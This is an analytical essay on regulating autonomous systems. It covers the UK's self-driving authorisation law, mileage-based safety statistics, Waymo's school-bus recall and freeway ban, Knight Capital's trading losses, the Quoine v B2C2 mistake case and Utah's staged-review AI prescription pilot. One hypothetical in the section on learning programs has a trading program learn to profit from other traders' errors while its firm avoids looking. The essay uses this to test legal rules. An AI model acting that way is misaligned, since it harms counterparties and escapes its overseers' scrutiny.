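The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which covers Great Britain, lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise a vehicle that passes a "self-driving test". To pass, a vehicle must have a feature that its maker intends to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so "safely and legally". A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. A car that needs a driver to stay ready to step in therefore fails the test.

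The other two words allow for some error. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. An authorisation also specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle passes, so a car could pass for motorways in dry weather but fail for city streets. These limits restrict where harm can happen but not how severe it can be, as do the ICRC's limits on area for weapons.

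Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the test's standard. The company must be of good repute and good financial standing, which partly answers Shavell's worry about firms that cannot pay for the harm they do. If the vehicle travels with nobody in charge, as a robotaxi does, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems during the journey. A person who sits ready to take over is a "user-in-charge", and section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects that person, with some exceptions, from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself.

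The Secretary of State can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Doing so without the company's agreement requires one of three grounds: someone has breached an authorisation requirement, the vehicle no longer passes the test everywhere it should, or the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction. A single infraction is enough, and the Secretary of State can suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone during an enquiry. An infraction is anything that would be an offence, or would incur a penalty charge, if a person had been driving, assuming nothing could be proved about that person's state of mind. The Secretary of State can also order the company to prevent similar infractions, compensate other road users or pay a penalty.

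It is consistent to approve a car that will sometimes break the law and to treat each breach as a ground for withdrawing approval. The approval test concerns how often the car breaks the law, while the power to withdraw lets a regulator respond to what a particular breach reveals. The regulator may also decide to take no action over a breach.

Most of this scheme is not yet in operation. The Act became law in May 2024, and the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The consultation on a draft closed on 9 September 2026, and ministers intend to put the final version to Parliament in 2027 (UK government, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for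 automated vehicles*, 2026).

The Act requires the principles to aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) drafts ten principles, including obeying temporary restrictions such as roadworks and responding safely to the emergency services. Assessors would look for these behaviours much as a driving examiner does, using evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. It expects early deployments to be too small for statistically significant conclusions, and casualty figures become available only after the decision to authorise.

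### How many miles a test needs

Treat each mile as a trial with a chance p of a fatal crash, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)^n. To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean miles that a car with a rate of p would manage them at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The first logarithm is about −3 and, when p is small, the second is about −p. So the tester needs approximately

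n = 3/p

failure-free trials. Lonkar's figure of 3,000 flawless purchases for an error rate of 0.1% follows the same rule.

Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, applied this kind of calculation to driving in 2016. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on American roads in 2013, a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death, the figure in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would take almost 38 years to drive that far. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

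Even then, the tester would have shown only that the vehicle matches the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. If a careful and competent driver had half the average death rate, the required distance would double to 550 million miles. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common than deaths. RAND gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the vehicle matches the average driver's injury rate.

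The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The UK government cites Waymo's peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, the cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims, though it too used data from Waymo.

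These results are good evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths. At average American rates, there would be about 44 reported injuries over 56.7 million miles, enough to make a large reduction visible, but only about 0.6 deaths. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would therefore have a 54% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone.

Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that by November 2026 Waymo was claiming a 95% reduction in serious crashes and an 82% reduction in crashes causing injury. The categories may not match the earlier ones exactly, but the record doesn't appear to have worsened as the fleet grew. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) gives a partial check from federal data. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year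 as the company added cars, but its crash rate per million miles was falling.

All these totals combine miles driven by different versions of the software, but the 3/p rule strictly applies only to a system that stays the same. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks. If a regulator counted only the current version's miles, the total would never exceed 12 million. Even 12 million miles without a death could show only that the death rate was below 25 per 100 million miles, or 23 times the human rate. Counting every earlier mile in full would assume that no update had made the cars worse.

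A sensible regulator would choose something in between, depending on what the engineers had changed. If they only corrected the map of one car park, nearly all the old evidence still applies. But a new method of predicting what other road users will do could affect almost any situation. In 2025, such a change caused Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After Waymo released software with a new prediction method on 20 August 2025, a car could stop for a school bus, calculate that it might be blocking the bus, and drive on too early. The feature was not known to have caused this problem before the update.

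Waymo set out what happened next in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator:

- **Mid-September 2025:** Waymo deployed the update broadly.
- **22 September:** A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's field monitoring detected the event, the first known case.
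- **October:** Engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause.
- **30 October:** A safety committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal release schedule.
- **5 to 17 November:** Waymo installed the correction on all affected vehicles.
- **2 December:** Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall.
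- **10 December:** Waymo submitted the recall report, which covered 3,067 vehicles.

The corrected software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying still for the bus. Waymo had finished the repair two weeks before it decided on the recall, and no car had to visit a workshop. The recall was therefore useful mostly for the public record it created.

Waymo knew of no collisions from the fault, but it knew of 12 citations for events between 25 September and 14 November. Michigan Public (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus in September, and that the federal regulator opened an investigation in October after a media report. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passings.

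The 56.7 million miles that Waymo had studied by January 2025 could not have revealed this fault, because the update did not exist yet. A test of the new software might have revealed it, but only if a car waited beside a school bus long enough to trigger the error. The fault came from a combination of two parts of the software that each had a reasonable purpose, and such combinations are hard to list in advance. Waymo took 56 days from the first known event to repair the last vehicle.

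### California's notices of noncompliance

Until July 2026, police in California could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation, because state law required them to cite a licensed person. In 2025, officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket. The Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) describes the "notice of AV noncompliance" that police have been able to issue since 1 July. The notice goes to the manufacturer because the manufacturer can correct the car's behaviour.

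The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) memo *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes how alleged violations are reported. An officer who sees one can tell the car's remote operator about it and leave the notice with the registration papers. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV. An officer who reasonably believed that the driving put others at risk of injury can request a priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

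After the notice, the DMV reviews the incident and, if necessary, investigates. According to Jacobs in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the manufacturer's permit if the manufacturer cannot fix the problem. The DMV can also limit where a fleet drives, how fast and in what conditions. The notice is therefore more serious than an ordinary ticket, since one car's illegal turn can lead to restrictions on every car with the same software.

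There seems to be no public count of notices yet, so it is hard to know how often police use them. The best evidence of how California now responds to single acts is an order that the DMV issued on 11 November 2026. It is unclear whether any notice contributed to the order, but the DMV based it on particular incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways.

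Waymo had already tried to correct its cars' behaviour in construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company stopped freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), and four months later some of them drove into a construction zone again. A regulator that relied on the June correction to approve the cars would have been mistaken.

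### Single acts or the overall rate

Some people argue that only the overall rate of harm should count. If a fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers would over the same distance, restricting it because of an illegal turn could put more people in human-driven cars and cause more injuries. RAND makes a related point about approval, that deploying imperfect cars early could help them improve sooner and save more lives overall, although a public backlash after a crash could also end the industry. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, who cited the company's overall record when announcing the school-bus recall. He said that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

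Counting violations can also be unfair to a large fleet. Suppose a human driver commits one infraction every 10,000 miles and a robotaxi commits one every 100,000. A robotaxi fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would commit 20 infractions a week, and one company would be responsible for all of them. Withdrawing approval after any one infraction would ban a fleet that breaks the law a tenth as often as people do. Penalties based on the number of violations should therefore account for the distance driven.

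But an overall rate can hide a serious fault. If the same fleet injures 80% fewer people than average drivers, it will cause about 16 injuries a year. Suppose a school-bus error injures one child every two years. That would raise the yearly total by about 3%, while chance alone would typically move it up or down by four injuries. Someone watching only the total would probably never notice the error. Yet children would face a risk that better software could remove, and the British draft principles warn against a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

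A single violation by a robotaxi is also evidence about other cars, whereas one by a human driver is mainly evidence about that driver. When a Waymo car passed a school bus in September 2025, thousands of others were running the same software, and any of them might have done the same in similar circumstances. Shared errors were a problem in the purchasing example, but here they make each violation more informative. Violations also provide a warning before anyone is hurt. The school-bus fault caused no collisions, so crash statistics alone would have given no reason to correct it.

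It is less clear that the penalty itself makes a company improve. Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor at San José State University, told CBS News for *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* that ticketing is the only way to force a company to do better. The school-bus case doesn't support a claim that strong, because Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known event three days before the earliest event that led to a citation. Citations and outside investigations may have made Waymo act faster, but the recall report doesn't show by how much. They matter more when a company's monitoring is poor or the company prefers not to share its findings.

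Penalties can also lead companies to change their software for the worse. The school-bus error came from a feature intended to keep cars from blocking buses. If police often cite cars for blocking traffic but seldom for moving off too early, a company has a reason to make its cars move off sooner. A reviewer should therefore ask what caused an act, and what else the proposed correction might change, before demanding that the act never happen again.

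The case for judging single acts is strongest when regulators treat them as evidence about a particular situation. The DMV did this when it removed Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways but left them on surface streets, where their overall record still counts in their favour. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo may be able to provide that proof for construction zones. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 goes wrong, the 3/p rule would require 3,000 flawless encounters. Waymo could collect these with trained specialists behind the wheel, but the cars would need to run the software it intends to put back on the freeway.

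## Limits on every trading order, and the date at which a programmer's knowledge counts

Trading programs act even faster than robotaxis, but their actions are easier to check. Every order is a short message with a price and a quantity, and the firm's software can compare it with a limit before it reaches an exchange. Regulators in America and Europe require these automatic limits and mostly leave the choice of trades to the firms.

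Limits can keep a bad trade off the market, but they don't settle who bears the loss if one gets through. A court may then have to decide whether the trade was a mistake, even though no person knew about it when it happened. The American broker Knight Capital lost money in 2012 when it traded without adequate limits, and a dispute over cryptocurrency in Singapore raised the question about mistakes.

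### The missed server at Knight Capital

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. In about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its automatic order router made trades that cost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, investigated and published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

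The router took customers' "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which Knight abandoned in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg once the market had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would no longer stop by itself if anything restarted it.

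In 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. Knight intended the code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

On 1 August, the seven updated servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven updated servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

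The router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 parent orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those stocks. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own (a short position) in the other 74.

The SEC found missing checks at almost every stage:

| Moment | What Knight lacked | What the check could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the counter in 2005 | A rule that staff must retest old code | Revealed that Power Peg could no longer stop |
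| Installation from 27 July 2012 | A second technician to check the work | Found the missed server |
| Before the market opened on 1 August | A procedure for acting on error messages | Led staff to the fault before trading began |
| Each order leaving the router | A comparison with the orders that had entered it | Blocked orders for shares Knight had already traded |
| The running total | A firm-wide limit that could block new orders | Stopped the router as its positions grew |
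| After the fault appeared | Guidance on when to disconnect a system | Shortened the 45 minutes |

The error messages were a particularly good opportunity to catch the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

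Having a second technician check the installation would have been the cheapest remedy, and the SEC thought that this simple step could have averted the whole event. But it protects only against a faulty installation, while the limits on orders and totals could also have reduced the damage from many other faults.

Knight reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they met the SEC's requirements. Its reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million because it kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight corrected that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could also send bad orders.

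### Why a limit on each order is not enough

One of Knight's limits kept the price of an order within 9.5% of the best market price at the time the router received it. This limit did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included the 212 parent orders. Even if it had applied, many of the child orders would probably have passed, because the SEC reported price moves of more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks.

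A limit on the size of each order would not have helped much either, because a broker of Knight's size could hardly block orders as small as these. The 4 million trades involved 397 million shares, or about 100 shares each. If few of the trades cancelled each other out, Knight's final positions of $6.65 billion work out to roughly $1,660 per trade.

The total was large because the router made so many trades before anyone stopped it. If it makes r trades a second, each worth m, and runs for T seconds, the position grows to

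r × m × T.

For Knight, this is about 1,480 per second × $1,660 × 2,700 seconds, or $6.6 billion. A limit on each order reduces only m. A way to stop the program reduces T. At the average rate, stopping the router after one minute would have left Knight with positions of about $148 million and a loss of about $10 million. A cap on the total limits the position directly, because the router has to stop when it reaches the cap.

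Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to a system that could block orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at that limit could have stopped the router almost immediately. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but the monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise alerts, its figures were inaccurate when trading was heavy, and the account mixed trades from several sources. Knight already had automatic controls that shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits, so it knew how to build one.

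A busy day could trigger a low cap even without a fault, and a broker that stops suddenly leaves its customers' orders unfilled. A cap on positions limits losses only indirectly. Shares bought for $2 million can lose no more than $2 million, but losses on shares sold short have no limit because the price can keep rising. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, and could have lost much more in a falling or rising market.

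Other investors need protection as well. Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in the 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%, which gave some people worse prices. A position that a large broker could easily afford might still distort the price of a small company's shares. Many of the router's orders also broke the rules on short selling, because Knight had not arranged to borrow the shares and had marked the sales incorrectly. A cap would have reduced the number of illegal sales but would not have prevented the first one.

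### What the American and European rules require

The SEC had already required a cap on totals. Its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from November 2010 and applies to brokers and dealers with access to exchanges. Their controls must be reasonably designed to prevent:

- orders that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders outside suitable price or size limits, whether the software checks them singly or over a short period
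- duplicate orders

Firms must also have controls to ensure that they comply with other trading regulations. They must review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and did not notice this drafting error.

The rule allows a program to make unsupervised choices as long as the firm limits their consequences. A person does not have to approve each trade or decide which shares the program should buy, and nobody could at 1,480 trades a second. The €50 card limited the purchasing agent in a similar way, but the trading rule also limits the total, which the card does only if someone limits the number of purchases.

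Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule, a small penalty compared with the $460 million Knight had already lost. Knight had not connected its limits to its router, apparently because its reviewers had not understood the risk. Shavell's argument for regulation, that firms take too little care when others bear the harm, doesn't explain much of this failure, because Knight bore that loss itself.

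Under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, trading is algorithmic if a computer automatically determines individual parameters of an order, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains. Software that only chooses which exchange receives an order does not count. If software has set any parameter of the order, such as its price, the rules apply even when a person is involved, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. This seems right, since a trader who approves hundreds of orders a day may not check them carefully.

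A set of technical standards called RTS 6 contains the detailed requirements. Britain applies its own version, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how ten trading firms were complying with it. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes the stages:

- **Before deployment:** The firm tests whether the program works with the exchange's systems. It also runs the program in a simulated market, including periods of stress, to see whether it behaves as intended.
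- **First use:** The firm releases the program in a controlled way. Some firms began with small pilot trades and examined them closely.
- **Each order:** Automatic controls check the order before it reaches the market. Many firms ran these checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.
- **After trading:** Surveillance software looks for signs of market abuse, and staff investigate its alerts.

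RTS 6 also requires firms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders in an emergency. The switch can shorten T in the formula, but it cannot undo completed trades.

All ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, but their testing was less consistent. Some simulations covered too few market conditions. Thirteen years after Knight missed a server when deploying its program, some firms had unclear or out-of-date procedures for testing and deploying theirs. The FCA later asked two firms for formal assurances that they would make progress (FCA, *Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

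Firms also have to decide which changes to a program are material enough to need a new review. Most of the ten had a clear definition, and some checked for material changes that staff had wrongly classified as minor. Knight's experience suggests that such checks are worthwhile, because moving a counter in 2005 probably seemed like a minor change. Some firms avoided the problem by requiring a senior manager to approve every change.

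Limits on orders are a poor way to detect market abuse, because a series of ordinary-looking orders can mislead other traders about supply or demand. The FCA found that some firms considered such risks mainly in surveillance after trading, and it wants them to consider these risks during development and testing too. A test could show, for example, whether a program often places large orders and cancels them just before anyone can accept them.

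The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, issued guidance for supervisors on 26 February 2026. It covers controls on orders, testing, governance, outsourced trading systems and, briefly, artificial intelligence (AI) (ESMA, 2026). Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 explicitly mentions AI, but Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* reports that firms should consider in their annual self-assessments how AI affects their trading programs. The guidance is not binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

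An annual assessment is too slow to be the main check on a program that changes every day. The limits on orders and totals suit such a program better because they work the same way whether a person wrote its strategy or the program learned it.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market-maker, a trader that continually offers to buy and sell so that others can trade. Its program set prices using data from other exchanges. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes how a password change led to a lawsuit.

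On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program. The program lost its price data and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Someone had disabled the notification that would have reported the fault. Other traders used up the remaining orders, and by 19 April hardly any were left.

Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine to trade with. With so few orders to value their positions against, the exchange's software calculated that they might be unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. The best price soon came from B2C2, another market-maker, whose program set its prices using the 20 best orders on the exchange. In case there were too few orders, Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who designed the program, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether.

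B2C2 sold ether at roughly 250 times its market price of about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, it received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

A limit on the customers' orders would have stopped most of this. One customer, Pulsar, had only about 13.5 bitcoin, but Quoine's software committed it to pay about 3,000 because the exchange did not check whether an account could cover the trade. That check does not require knowing the right price of ether. A limit based on market prices would also have worked, but only if it used a different source from the failed feed or stopped trading whenever the feed was missing.

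Quoine could also have reserved the right to cancel such trades. In March 2017, it posted a statement on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". But it did not give users enough notice for the statement to become part of their contract, and the terms they had accepted described filled orders as irreversible. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake.

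### What the programmer knew

Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows of the mistake. Equity, a more flexible branch of the law, lets a court set aside a contract if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what a party knew or should have known, but nobody at B2C2 or Pulsar knew about these trades until the programs had made them.

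Four of the five appeal judges asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known when he chose the fallback price that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew while writing the software. The appeal court extended the period until the contract was formed, as WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* notes.

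The extension lets a court consider what a programmer learns after writing the program. If Boonen had learned on 18 April that Quoine's price feed had failed, and had left his program running to profit from it, the majority would have counted that knowledge, which a rule limited to the date of programming would have excluded.

The majority found that Boonen had neither the knowledge nor the motive. He had added the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. He had reduced it from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would accept it. He did not know about Quoine's fault until after the trades. The majority also held that the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. They had not been mistaken about the price, since both sides' programs had worked as designed. The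 trades were valid, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

The legal scholars Low and Mik had objected to the trial judge's approach, arguing that a programmer cannot know about a future mistake. The majority replied that the programmer only needs to have a type of mistake in mind, not the exact chain of events. That answer is reasonable when the programmer deliberately sets a trap, such as a program that offers goods at absurd prices and waits for a rival's software to fail.

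The majority's argument also depends on the traders' choice to trade through software without reserving a right to review the results. The judges saw no reason to add this "last look" for them. Leaving it out makes automated trades more predictable, which matters to a firm that has already made other trades in reliance on them. But it is hard to believe that Pulsar knowingly accepted the risk of paying 250 times the market price.

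### How a reasonable trader would have seen the trades

Lord Mance, dissenting, thought the majority assessed the programmer's knowledge at the wrong time. People who make a contract face to face know the state of the market, and a court takes this into account when it decides whether one of them noticed the other's mistake. Assessing knowledge at the date of programming leaves out the state of the market when the contract was made. Under that test, Boonen would have lost only if he had foreseen the particular failure, which was impossible, or had believed that nobody would ever accept his price except by mistake.

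Mance instead asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought about the trades. He held that a court should be able to set them aside if the only possible explanation was a fundamental error. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. Boonen's reaction supported this view, since he emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

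The majority used the same email as evidence that Boonen had not planned to exploit such a failure. Both interpretations are plausible, because the email shows that he recognised the error once he saw the trades and that they surprised him. The judges disagreed about whether knowledge gained after the trades should matter.

Mance's approach is fairer to the customers, and its limits address part of the worry about certainty. He would have reversed these trades under equity, which can protect an innocent third party who has since bought the coins. He also relied on nobody having suggested that a reversal would harm B2C2 or anyone else. But B2C2's program had already sold slightly less than a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine cancelled the trades. If it had sold all of them within seconds, a reversal could have required B2C2 to buy thousands of bitcoin at a new price.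 Faster trading by programs leaves less time for this kind of review.

### A program that learns after it is written

The majority's reasoning covers deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

The Singapore Court of Appeal described B2C2's program as deterministic and as unable to develop its own responses. The second feature is more important, because it is why the judges could trace the price back to a decision by Boonen. Determinism alone is not enough for that, since a trained model can produce the same output every time once its developers stop updating it, even though no person chose that output and the developers might not have predicted it.

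Suppose a firm writes a market-making program in January and lets it adjust its prices according to what has earned the most money. In March, the program starts offering ether at 50 times the market price whenever there are few other orders, because it has occasionally made sales at such prices when another trader's data failed. Profits rise, and nobody at the firm looks into why. In June, a customer's software accepts one of these offers.

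On the majority's test, the programmer in January did not know about the offers, so the June trade would probably stand. The longer period helps the customer if someone at the firm read a report in April showing the unusual sales and left the program running. But it also gives the firm a reason not to read its reports. The law treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge, though a firm that never looked might escape this rule. A customer could argue that the firm should have foreseen that a program rewarded for profit would learn to exploit mistakes. The majority's wording leaves some room for this argument, but a general instruction to make money is weak evidence of a plan to exploit anyone.

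A court could adapt the majority's test by treating each update as a new act of programming. If a person approves a new version every month, the court could ask what that person knew about the program's recent trades. This would work less well for a program that updates itself continuously, since there may be no approval to examine.

Mance's test is easier to apply here because it does not matter how the program arrived at its price. A reasonable trader in June would see a sale at 50 times the market price as an error, whether a person or a program chose the price. The test is harder to apply at less extreme prices. If the program sells at 1.3 times the market price, it may have detected a real shortage, or the buyer may have been in a hurry. A human trader's surprise is also weaker evidence of an error if the program uses information the trader lacks.

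Mance would presumably let such a trade stand, since an error would not be the only explanation. A program could therefore learn to take small amounts from many mistakes. If it gained €1 from each of 100,000 faulty orders, it would make €100,000, and no single trade would look absurd. Knight's individual trades looked ordinary too, but a cap on positions would not catch this program if it quickly sold whatever it bought. Someone would have to examine its trades together to find where the profit came from.

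An exchange can use its own rules to remove much of the uncertainty about trades at extreme prices. The rules could state how far a price must be from a named reference price before the exchange will cancel a trade, and how soon it must cancel. Traders would then know before they activate a program which of its trades might not be final, and a court would not need to work out what the programmer had in mind.

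## Prescription renewals in Utah, where doctors check the first cases and the software then acts alone

In a pilot that began in Utah in January 2026, software from the health technology company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Doctors check every renewal in the first phase. If the results are good enough, they will move to checking renewals after they are issued, and then to checking only a sample. Unlike a mistaken trade, which is complete in an instant, a mistaken prescription usually does its harm over days or weeks, so a doctor who reviews it late may still prevent some of that harm.

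American law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can waive state rules for a limited test.

### What the software may renew

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. It ran for 12 months, and Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to 12 more months.

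A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a database of dispensed prescriptions. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent tests and whether the treatment is working. If a renewal fits clinical guidelines, the software can authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply, but it cannot start a new medicine or change a dose.

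The agreement lists 192 medicines, including vitamins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion does not cover every drug that may need lab tests. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the memo gives as an example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant.

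The software must pass a case to a doctor if it is complex, falls outside the guidelines or involves conflicting information, such as a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal to a doctor. Doctronic must tell pharmacists which renewals came from the software.

These rules limit how much medicine each renewal can provide, but even a permitted amount can cause serious harm. A 90-day supply of a blood thinner that a patient already takes could kill them if they have begun to bleed internally.

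### How the checks fall away

Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was a study of 500 urgent-care cases, two of whose authors were the company's founders. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them. Treating a new complaint is a different job from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug, so the state needed evidence about renewals. The agreement has doctors produce that evidence by checking real cases:

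| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the software has acted |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of cases passed to doctors |

Press accounts differ from these terms. Fortune (2026) reports that the company plans to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the same figure. The agreement lists nine classes, so this would mean 2,250 checks instead of 250. For phase two, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes review of a 10% sample, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case.

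Reviewing a renewal after the software has issued it can still limit the harm from an error. If a doctor finds a mistake two days into a 90-day supply, the patient can stop taking the tablets, but the review comes too late to prevent a reaction to the first dose.

The agreement lists the rates Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but it sets no pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce says in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the company must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two, so the first phase does not automatically end with the 250th patient. Setting the pass mark in advance would still be better, because a company and a regulator that both want a pilot to succeed may be lenient once they have seen the results.

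### What 250 flawless cases could show

By the 3/p rule from the section on vehicles, 250 flawless cases would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ 250, or about 1.2%, which is 12 bad renewals in every 1,000. If the next 1,000 cases were also flawless, the limit would fall to 3 ÷ 1,250, or 0.24%.

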